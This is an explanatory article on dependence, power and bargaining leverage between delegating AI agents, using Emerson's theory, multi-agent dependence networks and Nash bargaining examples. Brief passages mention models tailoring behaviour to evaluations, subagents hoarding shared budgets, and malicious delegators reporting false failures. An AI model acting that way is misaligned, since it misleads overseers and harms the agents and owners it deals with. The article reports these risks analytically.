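# Power asymmetries in task delegation among interacting AI agents

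## What do dependence, power and leverage mean between AI agents?

An AI agent delegates when it hands part of its work to another agent. Power between the two is asymmetric when one needs the other more than the other needs it. The less dependent agent can press for better terms or withhold its work, and it can do considerable damage just by failing. Sociologists and economists developed the main ideas for describing such relations decades ago to explain people and firms, and these ideas also apply to AI agents with some adjustments.

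An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a sequence of actions without a person directing each step. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines agents similarly and adds that access to tools such as a search engine, an inbox or a calendar lets them act in the world as well as answer questions. Every agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is usually a person or a firm but can be another agent.

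In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe delegation as transferring some authority to act and some responsibility for the result, as well as dividing up the job. The agent that hands over the task is the delegator, and the agent that takes it on is the delegatee. The term mostly excludes jobs simple enough for an ordinary subroutine.

### Three arrangements

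In the simplest arrangement, all the agents belong to one owner, and an agent called the orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to subagents. A firm's research agent might send one subagent to search the literature and another to check the figures, then combine their results. Each subagent may see only its own part of the task.

Peer agents have equal standing, so none can command another. For example, a coding agent might ask a testing agent to run checks, and the testing agent might later ask the coding agent for help. Peers may or may not share an owner.

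Agents with different owners can also trade in a market. Tomašev and colleagues propose decentralised hubs where delegators advertise tasks and agents (or people) submit bids. The delegator checks the bidders' credentials, may negotiate with them in ordinary language, and then agrees a contract. The core idea already appeared in the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which an agent announces a task, others bid according to their capabilities, and the announcer picks a bidder. The market differs from the other arrangements in that each agent may be serving a principal whose aims its counterpart doesn't know.

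The arrangements can occur in the same chain of delegation because a delegatee can itself delegate. For example, a subagent inside one firm may buy part of its work from an unfamiliar agent outside it.

### Emerson's principle and the terms built on it

The basic account of power in such relations comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation rather than of a person or group. The same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that someone has power is empty unless one also says over whom.

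Power between agents comes from dependence. Agent A depends on agent B to the extent that A needs something for its goals that B controls and that A cannot get as well elsewhere. Emerson's principle is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which he wrote as Pab = Dba. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, or Pba = Dab, so fully describing any pair takes both equations.

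An agent depends more on another when the goals that the other can help or hinder matter more to it, and less when it can achieve those goals outside the relationship. Emerson called the importance of these goals motivational investment. The idea applies to AI agents even if they don't want anything, because their instructions or the payment attached to the task determine how much a goal matters.

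Availability has to include how hard the alternatives are to take up. An employee with other job offers depends less on the current employer, but only if it is easy to accept one of them. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a delegating agent can do the task itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one, each with a different cost and degree of confidence.

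Emerson illustrated the principle with two children who have only each other to play with, so each depends equally on the other. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, that child depends less on the old friend, while the old friend's dependence stays the same. Emerson predicted that the child with two playmates would slowly come to dominate, though neither of the original two has become stronger or cleverer. A delegator gains power over its usual delegatee in the same way when a second supplier of the same work appears.

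He wrote that dependence is "directly proportional" to investment and inversely proportional to availability, but he claimed only the direction of each effect and considered the exact form of the joint relationship an empirical question. He also thought that no single way of measuring the concepts could be the proper one, so Dba has no numerical value until somebody chooses a measure.

Power is then the ability of one agent to change what another can achieve, whether or not it uses that ability. Emerson's definition was narrower, the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome, and he noted that such power shows only when A demands something B would rather not do. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects several rival definitions. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.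 The economist Pranab Bardhan defined power in game theory terms, as A's ability to alter the game so that the outcome for B changes. The first, broader definition suits software better, since a delegatee that crashes halfway through a job can ruin the delegator's result without demanding anything.

Leverage is power that an agent can use to get better terms in a particular dealing. If many agents depend on one weather service, the service has power over all of them. But if it sells at a fixed public price that its software cannot change, it has no leverage over what they pay. The closest idea to leverage in De Luca's collection is a sufficient condition for power from the economist Samuel Bowles. A has power over B if A can, by imposing or threatening sanctions, change B's actions in ways that further A's interests, while B cannot do the same to A. This condition covers only one-sided power,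 whereas Emerson's equations also cover pairs in which each party has power over the other.

Exploitation means using leverage to take value or compliance that the other agent would refuse to give if it had a reasonable alternative. A high price alone is not exploitation, because a delegator might willingly pay it for better work even when other sellers are available. People can disagree about which alternatives count as reasonable.

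### Capability, authority and negotiating skill

An agent's capability, or what it can do, is distinct from its power over others. A mediocre agent with the only login to a client's archive has far more power than a superb translation agent competing with twenty equally good ones. Emerson deliberately left personal traits, skills and possessions out of his theory because their effect on power varies between relations. He asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher over its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he favored scarcity as the explanation. Capability still matters indirectly, since an unusually able agent is harder to replace.

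An actor's position in a network can be enough to give it power. *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) describes three actors in a row, each able to make a deal with at most one neighbour. The middle actor can choose between two partners, while each end actor can deal only with the middle one, so the middle actor has more power even if all three are otherwise identical. The paper treats personal factors such as charisma as a possible addition to this account.

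Formal authority is the right to give a command. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, separates that right from the probability that anyone will obey. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a related distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole, between formal authority and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. It argues that an AI system can acquire real authority over managers' decisions by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while the managers keep the final signature. An orchestrator could similarly lose control of a job by signing off on data that only one of its subagents has read.

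Authority can also be narrower than power. Emerson regarded it as power that a group has legitimised and, in doing so, restricted. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but the faculty would oppose a dean who ordered the professor to polish the dean's car. Similarly, an owner's permission settings may let an orchestrator reassign a subagent's task but not read the subagent's stored passwords.

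Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They warn that a delegatee may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent, because language models tend to follow instructions and to please whoever issues them. An agent might therefore obey another agent that it does not depend on, so compliance is weak evidence of power in Emerson's sense unless we also know what the agent stood to lose by refusing.

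Negotiating skill is an agent's ability to use its position to get good terms. An agent in a strong position may still ask for too little, and a persuasive agent may talk a counterpart in a stronger position into a poor deal. It is hard to tell from a single bargain whether skill or position produced the outcome. An experimenter can separate their effects by giving the same model strong and weak positions in turn, or by putting different models in the same position.

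### Dependence in both directions

The delegator needs the work, while the delegatee needs the task, the pay for it, or the permissions and computing budget that come with it. The delegatee's need can be severe. In the *Agent Contracts* (2026) scheme, an agent that exceeds its resource budget is automatically terminated. The paper also observes that language-model agents usually exist for only one task, so sanctions against an individual agent are ineffective. Only the agent's owner might need future business. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the delegatee as rigorously as the delegator, with compensation if the delegator cancels the task.

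Asymmetry is then the difference between two dependences. Emerson defined the power advantage of A over B as Pab minus Pba, which by his principle equals Dba minus Dab. He gave made-up figures for a group and its most valued member. The group depends on the member to degree 5 and the member on the group to degree 1, so the group's advantage is 1 − 5 = −4. If the group then grants the member enough prestige to raise the member's dependence to 5, the difference drops to zero. The relation nevertheless contains more power than before, because each side now has substantial power over the other.

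The sum of two agents' dependence on each other deserves attention as well as the difference. Gulati and Sytch (2007) call the sum joint dependence, and they measured both in the relationships between two major US car manufacturers and their suppliers. They expected a manufacturer with a power advantage to get more out of a relationship, but it got less. A supplier's advantage made no difference to the manufacturer's results. High joint dependence went with better performance, partly because the firms acted jointly and exchanged better information. It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to software agents, because a delegatee that exists for a single task has little time to build a working relationship.

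Emerson's account reached the study of firms through resource dependence theory. Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) explained organisations' behaviour by the outside resources they need and who controls those resources. In an example from Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies that few others could make in volume, and Fisher relied on General Motors as its main buyer. According to AcaWiki's *The external control of organizations*, the book traces dependence to a resource's importance, the concentration of control over it, and discretion over its allocation. Discretion is a useful addition to Emerson's account for AI systems, where an orchestrator may decide which agents get computing power without owning any. The theory also describes ways for a firm to manage its dependence, from keeping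 a second supplier to buying the first. The evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies used data on whole industries, which may reveal little about single firms, and Casciaro and Piskorski's *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption* (2005) called the theory "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research".

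### When the agents share an owner

Ownership changes what is at stake when one agent depends on another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. If one firm owns the orchestrator and every subagent, a subagent that charges more only moves money within the firm. The orchestrator still depends on its subagents, and the whole job may still fail if one of them does, so the firm worries about reliability rather than about one agent extracting better terms from another. When the agents have different owners, a better deal for one agent can be a loss for another owner.

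Agents with the same owner can still have different goals. If a designer rewards each subagent for its own piece of work, the subagents may hoard a shared budget. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite controlled experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to evaluations. Leverage can therefore arise inside a single firm, but only if the agents' objectives are faulty, whereas between firms it can arise simply because each agent serves its own principal well.

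### An example with three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C each have a different owner. A earns 100 for a finished report but needs another agent to do one data subtask. B can do the subtask at a cost of 20, and C can do it at a cost of 40. Assume C sells at cost, so its price is 40 and it has nothing to bargain over.

Once B has started, switching to C costs A a further 30. This switching cost covers everything needed to replace a delegatee, including the work and context that the replacement must rebuild. In Emerson's terms, the 100 measures how much the goal matters to A, while C's price and the switching cost measure how available the subtask is elsewhere. A and B settle the price that A pays B between themselves.

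## How does one AI agent come to depend on another?

In the example of A, B and C, agent A split the report in a way that left it with a data subtask it cannot do itself. A different split might have called for different help or none. Dependence builds up during a task as the delegator makes such choices, and the delegatee comes to need things from the delegator too.

### How dependence builds up during a task

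A starts by dividing the report into parts, which determines what skills it will need from other agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing tasks into modules because a delegator can match a narrow subtask to a suitable agent more reliably than it can match a general request. However, a very narrow subtask may suit only one agent. Many agents can tidy a table of sales figures, but few may be able to read an old archive in one company's own format. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest drawing up several divisions and keeping the alternatives in case circumstances change. An agent with only one plan depends on whichever agents that plan requires.

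Lacking a skill is different from lacking a resource. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that wants an English word in Portuguese and knows a bilingual agent with a dictionary. The bilingual agent can translate the word or lend the dictionary, and they assume that lending is less of a burden because translating interrupts its other work. For AI agents, doing the task may be preferable to sharing the resource. A firm may let its agent answer questions about a customer database but refuse to give an outside agent the login. The outside agent then depends on the firm's agent even if it has the skill to run the query itself.

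To choose a delegatee, A has to find out which agents exist and what they can do. It might consult a registry that lists agents' skills, past work and availability. A then depends on the registry to know its alternatives, and won't know about a capable agent that the registry leaves out. Delegating also takes work, since A has to negotiate, agree a contract and check the result. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an agent should do some short, predictable and unimportant tasks itself. These tasks therefore create little dependence.

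Once B is working, A depends on it for time as well as skill. C may be able to do the subtask, but it can no longer replace B if it needs two days and the report is due tomorrow. Both A and B also rely on things that neither controls, such as an outside service that may fail or the price of computing power. B may also find that it needs a bigger budget than A gave it. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen frequently because budgets are hard to estimate precisely in complex environments. B then cannot finish without A's agreement, and A must either pay more or look for a replacement.

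A has to check the work B returns. It can run code against test cases, but for an open-ended research summary it may have to trust B or pay for an expensive review. Having more suppliers doesn't solve this problem, because A may be unable to tell a good summary from a bad one, whoever writes it. A could ask several agents for the same summary and compare their answers, but it would have to pay for each one, and the agents might all make the same mistake.

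Finally, A has to fit B's data into the rest of the report. If the figures contradict another part, B may be the only agent that can trace their source. A may also find an error long after accepting the work, so A may still need B after paying it.

### What the delegatee needs

B needs a usable description of the task. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in capability, experience or authority large enough to hinder communication and cause errors. An experienced person may overestimate what a junior colleague knows and leave important details out of a request. A highly capable orchestrator could do the same with a weaker subagent. The subagent might not ask for the missing details, because language models tend to go along with instructions.

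In a hierarchy, the orchestrator may be a subagent's only source of permissions, budget and information about the wider task. Peers are more likely to have other sources for these. Because the orchestrator is central, its failure can also disrupt every subagent. Even a working orchestrator becomes a bottleneck when it has too many agents to track.

A delegatee may need its delegator most after finishing the work. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a contract withholds payment until the delegator or an authorised third party approves the result. The delegatee also has to put down a deposit before it starts, and it needs a signed record of success because its reputation affects what work it can get later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious delegator could report false failures to drive a competitor out of the market. The delegator probably depends on the delegatee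 most shortly before delivery, when a replacement would have the least time to catch up. The advantage can therefore pass from one agent to the other within a single job.

### Dependence theory

Researchers began to formalise these relations long before language models existed. *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992) treats dependence as an objective relationship that helps to explain why autonomous agents interact. It describes one-sided and two-sided dependence and patterns involving several agents or several goals, and shows how existing dependences can produce new ones. It also links dependence to influence. If A depends on B, we can expect A to want to influence B, and B to have the power to influence A. The second expectation is close to Emerson's principle.

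Sichman and Demazeau turned the theory into something an agent can compute. Each agent keeps a record of the other agents' goals, the actions they can perform, the resources they control and the plans they have. Leaving resources aside, agent i depends on agent j for a goal g, or Dep(i, j, g) for short, if three conditions hold:

- Agent i has the goal g and at least one plan for achieving it.
- Agent i cannot carry out any of its plans for g alone.
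- At least one of these plans includes an action that j can perform and i cannot.

Dependence is unilateral if Dep(i, j, g) holds but j doesn't depend on i for any of its own goals. It is mutual if each agent needs the other for the same goal, so that both Dep(i, j, g) and Dep(j, i, g) hold. Mutual dependence is a basis for cooperation. For example, a coding agent and a testing agent may both have the goal of releasing the same program. Dependence is reciprocal if the agents need each other for different goals, g and g′, so that Dep(i, j, g) and Dep(j, i, g′) hold. This is a basis for exchange. A translation agent, for instance, might need legal advice for one client while a legal agent needs a translation for another.

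An agent may also depend on several others at once. In OR-dependence, the agent needs only one of them, so no single one can stop the job by refusing. In AND-dependence, the agent needs all of them, so any one of them can stop it by refusing.

The formal definition is looser than the everyday meaning of dependence because Dep(i, j, g) holds even if fifty other agents could do the same work as j. It shows only that j can supply something i lacks. Judging how much i depends on j in Emerson's sense also requires knowing what alternatives i has and how hard they are to use. The definition is also stricter than the everyday meaning because it excludes an agent that could do the whole task alone, however slowly or badly. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, adopt a distinction that covers this case. Dependence is strong if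 an agent believes it needs another, and weak if it believes it would merely do better by relying on the other. Much delegation between AI agents is probably weak in this sense, since an orchestrator can often do a subtask itself, though less efficiently or less well.

Another gap arises because Sichman and Demazeau simplify their definitions of mutual and reciprocal dependence by counting only actions, leaving resources for later work. Under these definitions, a delegatee that needs only money or computing power from its delegator does not count as depending on it.

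One example used to illustrate the theory is a researcher who wants to write two papers. The researcher can write the first, on social simulation, alone. The second takes a multi-agent approach to the same subject and might go to a more prestigious conference, but it needs a section that nobody in the laboratory can write. The researcher therefore chooses the first paper. Then two experts on multi-agent systems join the laboratory, and the researcher switches to the second paper, which requires help from one of them. The newcomers made the researcher more dependent by making a more ambitious goal possible. The researcher can still go back to the simpler paper, though, which limits how much either newcomer could demand. An AI agent with access to a large market of specialists may likewise take on work it would otherwise have refused, and so become more dependent than an agent working alone.

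### A small network worked by hand

A dependence network can be represented as a directed graph. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) describes a version in which the nodes are agents and actions, and the arrows are labeled with goals. In a simpler version, all the nodes are agents, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first needs the second.

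Consider four agents, each with one goal and one plan.

| Agent | Goal | Steps in its plan | Step it can do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Market report | Analyse, write, check | Write |
| Checker | Market report | Analyse, write, check | Check |
| First analyst | Forecast | Analyse, write | Analyse |
| Second analyst | Price table | Analyse | Analyse |

The writer cannot analyse or check. Either analyst can do the analysis, but only the checker can check, so the writer has arrows to all three other agents. The checker cannot analyse or write, so it has arrows to both analysts and the writer. The first analyst has one arrow, to the writer. The second analyst can complete its price table alone, so it has no arrows. There are seven arrows in all.

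The writer and the checker are mutually dependent because each needs the other for the same report. The writer and the first analyst are reciprocally dependent because the writer needs analysis for the report and the analyst needs text for the forecast. The writer depends unilaterally on the second analyst, and the checker depends unilaterally on both analysts.

The writer has an OR-dependence on the two analysts, because it needs only one of them. It also has an AND-dependence, because it needs the checker as well as an analyst. If the second analyst leaves, the arrow from the writer to the first analyst stays the same, but the writer depends on that analyst far more than before. If the checker leaves, the writer can't produce the report.

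Sichman and Demazeau suggest that an agent send its proposal to the partner it expects to be most receptive. Here the writer should probably approach the first analyst, because it can offer that analyst text in return for the forecast. The second analyst has no such reason to help, but might do so for money.

Looking only at pairs of agents can hide a possible deal. The checker needs the first analyst, which doesn't need the checker. But the first analyst needs the writer, and the writer needs the checker. All three could gain if the first analyst does the analysis, the writer writes the forecast as well as the report, and the checker checks the report. Grossi and Turrini (2010) use dependence cycles like this one in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* to connect dependence theory with agreement in game theory.

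### Real and believed dependence

An agent can depend on another without either knowing it, but agents act on what they believe. If the registry that the writer uses omits the second analyst, the writer will believe that it has only one possible analyst and may accept poor terms, even though the second could do the work. An agent can also underestimate its dependence. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If the writer mistakenly believes that it can check the figures itself, it may not discover that it needs the checker until it has promised the report to a client.

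An agent can also be wrong about what others need from it. The writer may assume that the first analyst needs text for its forecast when the analyst plans to deliver only charts. Sichman and Demazeau call a two-way dependence locally believed if an agent infers it only from its own plans, and mutually believed if the agent also infers it from what it takes to be the other agent's plans. They acknowledge that the second term is a little misleading, because the belief still belongs to one agent. They expect an agent to have a better chance of getting help with a mutually believed dependence, since the other agent is then more likely to see why they need each other.

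Some of their assumptions fit AI agents poorly. They assume that agents never deliberately give false information, but agents with different owners may have good reason to hide how badly they need a deal. They also assume that every agent knows its own abilities completely and correctly, which an overconfident model does not. Finally, they assume that agents cannot make new plans while working, but a language-model agent often can, so it might escape a dependence by finding another way to reach its goal.

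### How an open choice becomes a locked one

An agent that starts with several good alternatives can lose them after choosing one. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". A buyer may have many potential suppliers before it signs a contract. But once the buyer and the chosen supplier have put time and money into working together, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. The competitive market has become a two-party relationship that both sides would find costly to leave.

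The example with A, B and C shows the same change in numbers. Before B starts, A could hire C for 40 and keep 60 of the 100 it earns for the report. After B has started, switching to C costs another 30, so A would keep only 30, minus anything it has already paid B. C is now a much worse alternative, even though its skills and price haven't changed.

Much of the difficulty of replacing an AI agent may come from the context it has accumulated. While working, B reads the client's files, learns which records are unreliable, tries some methods that fail and receives corrections from A. B may also have taken actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing the client's suppliers, and a replacement would have to work around them. Tomašev and colleagues say that a delegator should consider the overhead and wasted resources of switching before it replaces an agent mid-task.

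A human contractor keeps much of this knowledge in their head, but an AI agent's working record may consist largely of text and files that are easy to copy. If A and B have the same owner, a replacement might receive the entire record within seconds. If B belongs to another firm, that firm may refuse to release it, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a delegatee's intermediate findings can be trade secrets. Lock-in between AI agents may therefore depend more on who controls the record than on how hard it is to transfer. Tomašev and colleagues propose regularly saving snapshots of unfinished work, which would make switching easier. But a replacement would still have to interpret the record, and it might lack B's tools or permissions.

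The degree of lock-in also depends on the task. If A sends out a thousand short, unrelated queries and can check each answer immediately, it loses almost nothing by switching suppliers after any of them. Lock-in is more serious for long tasks in which each step builds on the last.

### Chains and shared suppliers

Suppose B passes part of the data subtask to a fourth agent, D. A has a contract with B but none with D, so A may be unable to monitor D or hold it liable, and B may not want A to know who D is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor D and send A a signed summary. A then depends on B for both the work and its knowledge of D.

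The alternatives at each step determine whether A also depends on D. If B can easily replace D, D's failure hardly matters to A. If B cannot replace D and A cannot replace B in time, A depends on D, possibly without knowing that D exists. This is one way existing dependences produce new ones, as Castelfranchi and colleagues described.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that longer chains also give misunderstandings more chances to spread. If B slightly misunderstands what A wants, D may carry out the mistaken request without questioning it, and any agents further down may do the same. A has to rely on every agent in the chain to notice such problems, although it chose only the first agent.

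Chains of dependence can also leave an agent with fewer alternatives than it seems to have. A might hire two data agents so that one can take over if the other fails. If both buy their data from D, A needs D whichever one it uses, even though the arrangement looks like OR-dependence. Similarly, if both agents run on the same underlying model, A depends on that model. An outage could stop both agents, and a flaw in the model could lead both to the same wrong answer, in which case comparing their answers would give A false confidence.

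Tomašev and colleagues call the large-scale version of this problem "cognitive monoculture". They warn that relying on a small number of models, agents or safety-training methods could create a single point of failure, with breakdowns spreading from agent to agent and even causing market crashes. The reasoning is plausible, but they give no figures for how concentrated agent systems are today. The severity would depend on how many agents share a supplier and how quickly they could switch.

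The same reasoning applies to registries, payment platforms and the servers that give agents access to tools. Common standards can make some of these easier to replace. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools, so a delegator doesn't need to learn a different private interface for each service. An agent can switch easily between two servers that offer the same data, but it has no alternative if only one server holds the data.

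## How does dependence become bargaining leverage?

If A could hire C instead of B, B may have to accept a lower price, even if C never does any work. Bargaining theory offers two ways to calculate how much lower, and they give different answers for the same job.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose first that C doesn't exist. A earns 100 for the report and B spends 20 producing the data, so a deal gives them 80 to share. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal.

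In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such deals. It uses each party's disagreement payoff, which is what the party receives while the two have not agreed. If A would get u_A from a deal and has a disagreement payoff of d_A, and likewise for B, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that economists had long attributed bargaining outcomes to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash assumed that bargainers were highly rational and equally skilled, so in his theory the outcome follows from their preferences, including their attitudes to risk, and from the payoffs they would receive if they failed to agree.

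If both agents want only to make as much money as possible on average, the product is largest when they equally split the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal over no deal. Each agent therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Without C, both disagreement payoffs are zero and the surplus is 80, so each agent gets 40 and the price is 60. Rasmusen's reason to expect equal splits is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough.

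If C is available again, its price would leave A with 60. If we treat that 60 as A's disagreement payoff, a deal with B adds only 20, which A and B split equally. A gets 70 and B gets 10, so B's price falls from 60 to 30.

Once B has started, hiring C would leave A with only 30 because of the switching cost. The surplus from staying with B is now 50, so A gets 55 (30 plus 25), B gets 25, and the price is 45. This assumes that A and B have not yet fixed a price and that B has not yet incurred its cost of 20. If B had already spent money it could not recover, A might be able to exploit that, a problem known as hold-up.

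### The outside-option principle

An equal split of the whole 80 would give A 40, while leaving for C would give it only 30. If A threatened to leave, B could ignore the threat, because A would hurt itself by carrying it out. It is therefore unclear why C should affect the price in the last calculation.

According to the outside-option principle, dependence shouldn't create bargaining leverage. An outside option is what a party receives if it leaves the negotiation for good and takes its best alternative. This option matters only if it beats what the party would get from ordinary bargaining, in which case the other side has to match it but has no reason to offer more.

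Before B starts, A can get 60 from C, more than the 40 it would get from an equal split with B. B has to match the 60, so B's price is 40, the same as C's. After B starts, A's outside option is worth only 30, so A and B split the 80 equally and the price goes back to 60, as if C did not exist.

| Situation | What A would keep by hiring C | Price if this is A's disagreement payoff | Price if it is only an outside option |
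|---|---|---|---|
| No C | – | 60 | 60 |
| Before B starts | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| After B starts | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The theories also imply different benefits from making it easier to switch. If A's alternative is a disagreement payoff, A gains half of any cut in the switching cost, so reducing it from 30 to 20 gains A 5. If the alternative is only an outside option, the same reduction gains A nothing, because leaving would still give it no more than the 40 it gets by staying. B would have to lower its price only if A brought the switching cost below 20.

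The principle comes from a model in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and delay makes any deal worth less to both. In equilibrium, the first offer gives the other party just as much as it could expect from refusing and continuing to bargain, so the two agree immediately. Giving a party the right to leave doesn't change the deal if leaving would be worse for it than continuing to bargain.

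In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against the common practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs, and reported that the principle performed well. Their subjects were people. The result concerns options that a bargainer can take only by leaving the negotiation, so it doesn't rule out Nash's solution in other settings.

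### Which theory fits which job

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the two approaches are compatible. In one of their models the parties settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, each model's outcome approaches a Nash solution, provided one chooses the right disagreement payoffs. The right choice depends on what each party receives while the dispute lasts or if an outside event ends it.

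Suppose A needs fresh data every day and uses C's service until it reaches a deal with B. A earns 60 a day during the talks. This is a true disagreement payoff, and B's daily price should be about 30. Similarly, wage talks during a strike depend on the income the workers and the firm each have while it lasts. If A needs only a single report, it gets nothing from C until it gives up on B, so the outside-option principle fits better.

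In a third case, talks break down without either side choosing to end them. B might accept another client's job at any moment, leaving A to hire C. The 60 A would get from hiring C then affects the price even though A never threatens to leave. If λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the rate at which delay erodes the value of a deal, A's disagreement payoff is 60 × λ/(λ + ρ). If λ is three times ρ, for instance, this payoff is 45. The surplus is then 35, so A gets 62.5 and the price is 37.5, between the prices that the two theories gave before B started.

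Each agent's share of the gain also depends on its patience. When the parties can reply to each other very quickly, A's share in the alternating-offers model approaches ρ_B/(ρ_A + ρ_B), where ρ_A and ρ_B measure how fast delay erodes the deal's value to each agent. If A has a tight deadline and loses value three times as fast as B, it would get only a quarter of the 80, or 20, and the price would be 80. But even after B has started, A could get 30 by switching to C. That option didn't help A when it was patient, but now B has to lower the price to 70 to match it.

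The way A runs the negotiation can matter as much as having an alternative. The survey by Binmore and colleagues compares two procedures for a seller with two possible buyers. We can reverse the roles and make A a buyer who can create 80 with B or 60 with C, where C can now bargain over its price too. If A has B and C bid against each other, it gets about 60, because C can undercut B whenever B asks for too much. If A has to negotiate with one at a time, it gets only about 40. Its threat to leave B is weak because turning to C would start another negotiation, in which A could expect about half of 60. A market where agents submit competing bids should therefore get a delegator a better deal than a directory that lists the same agents and leaves it to contact them one by one.

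Small changes in the rules can also leave the outcome undetermined. The outside-option principle assumes that a party may leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can present that offer as final, and the other side believes it in some equilibria but not in others. The economist Avner Shaked developed this version with fast telephone deals in mind, and it seems to fit software that sends an offer and closes the connection.

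Fast bargaining can also leave the theory unable to predict a price. If two parties are dividing a dollar in whole cents, and each loses less than 1 percent of the deal's value by waiting another round, every division is a possible equilibrium. The survey treats this as an unusual case, but agents that exchange offers in milliseconds lose almost nothing by waiting. Habits learned in training or an owner's instructions might then settle the price.

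### Why the middle of a line can be strong

So far A has been the only buyer. In larger groups, each agent's alternatives depend on what its possible partners can get from others.

In the earlier example of three agents in a line, each agent can close only one deal. If each neighbouring pair has 24 points to split, and the middle agent agrees on 12 points each with one neighbour, the other neighbour gets nothing, so it has reason to offer the middle agent 14. The first neighbour can then offer 16, and the bidding continues until the middle agent has nearly all 24.

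The middle agent's leverage depends on the limit of one deal. If it could deal with both neighbours, neither would have to outbid the other, and each pair might split its points equally. Sociologists call a network negatively connected when an exchange in one relationship rules out an exchange in another, and positively connected when it does not. A delegator with a single task fits the negative case. A software supplier that can run as many copies as it has customers is closer to the positive case, at least until it runs short of computing power. If the middle agent needs both neighbours to finish its job, its position becomes a weakness.

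The most central agent is not always the most powerful. In a line of five agents where each can close one deal, the middle agent has the shortest routes to everyone else. But each of its neighbours can deal instead with an end agent, which has no other partner. The second and fourth agents can therefore take nearly all the gains from a deal, and the middle agent is as weak as the end agents.

Bozzo and Franceschet found a similar difference between centrality and power in Europe's natural gas pipeline network. Norway ranked second on a standard measure of centrality, which gives countries high scores for being connected to other central countries, but was not in the top ten for power. Most of Italy's pipeline partners had few other partners, so it ranked third for power and missed the top ten for centrality. The rankings are based only on which countries share a pipeline, not on how much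 gas flows through it, so they describe the network's structure rather than gas prices.

Central agents have an advantage when work or money has to pass through them, because they can charge each time it does. An orchestrator that relays every message may have this advantage. Knowing more agents than anyone else would not be enough to give it one.

### What happened when people played these games

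*Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, reviews laboratory tests of these ideas by Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and others. In 1978 Cook and Emerson varied the value of exchanges while giving everyone the same number of partners. All exchanges were equally valuable in the balanced networks, while exchanges with a central participant were worth more in the unbalanced ones. The gap between the central participant's earnings and everyone else's shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. Participants can therefore gain power from having more valuable alternatives, even when everyone has the same number of them.

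A 1983 experiment by Cook, Emerson and two colleagues set the pattern for later work. The researchers randomly assigned people to fixed positions in a five-person network. Connected pairs exchanged offers over how to divide a fixed number of points, and got nothing if they ran out of time. In *Exchange Networks* (Bonacich, 2011), a computer simulation that cites this experiment, each pair divides 24 points and nobody can complete more than one exchange per round. The 1983 experimenters found that centrality failed to predict who had power in networks of this kind. They also limited what participants knew about the network and each other's profits, so that concern for fairness would not obscure the effect of position. Their results may therefore overstate how far people would press an advantage if they could see what others earned.

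An agent can gain leverage from its position in a network without any clever strategy. In Bonacich's simulation, agents that miss out on a deal offer more in the next round, while those that get one offer less. An agent with two weak neighbours rarely misses out, so it gradually gets better terms without knowing the shape of the network. *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* tested whether people in five networks adjust their offers this way. They generally did, but their reactions to being included and excluded were not equally strong, and varied with experience and the type of network.

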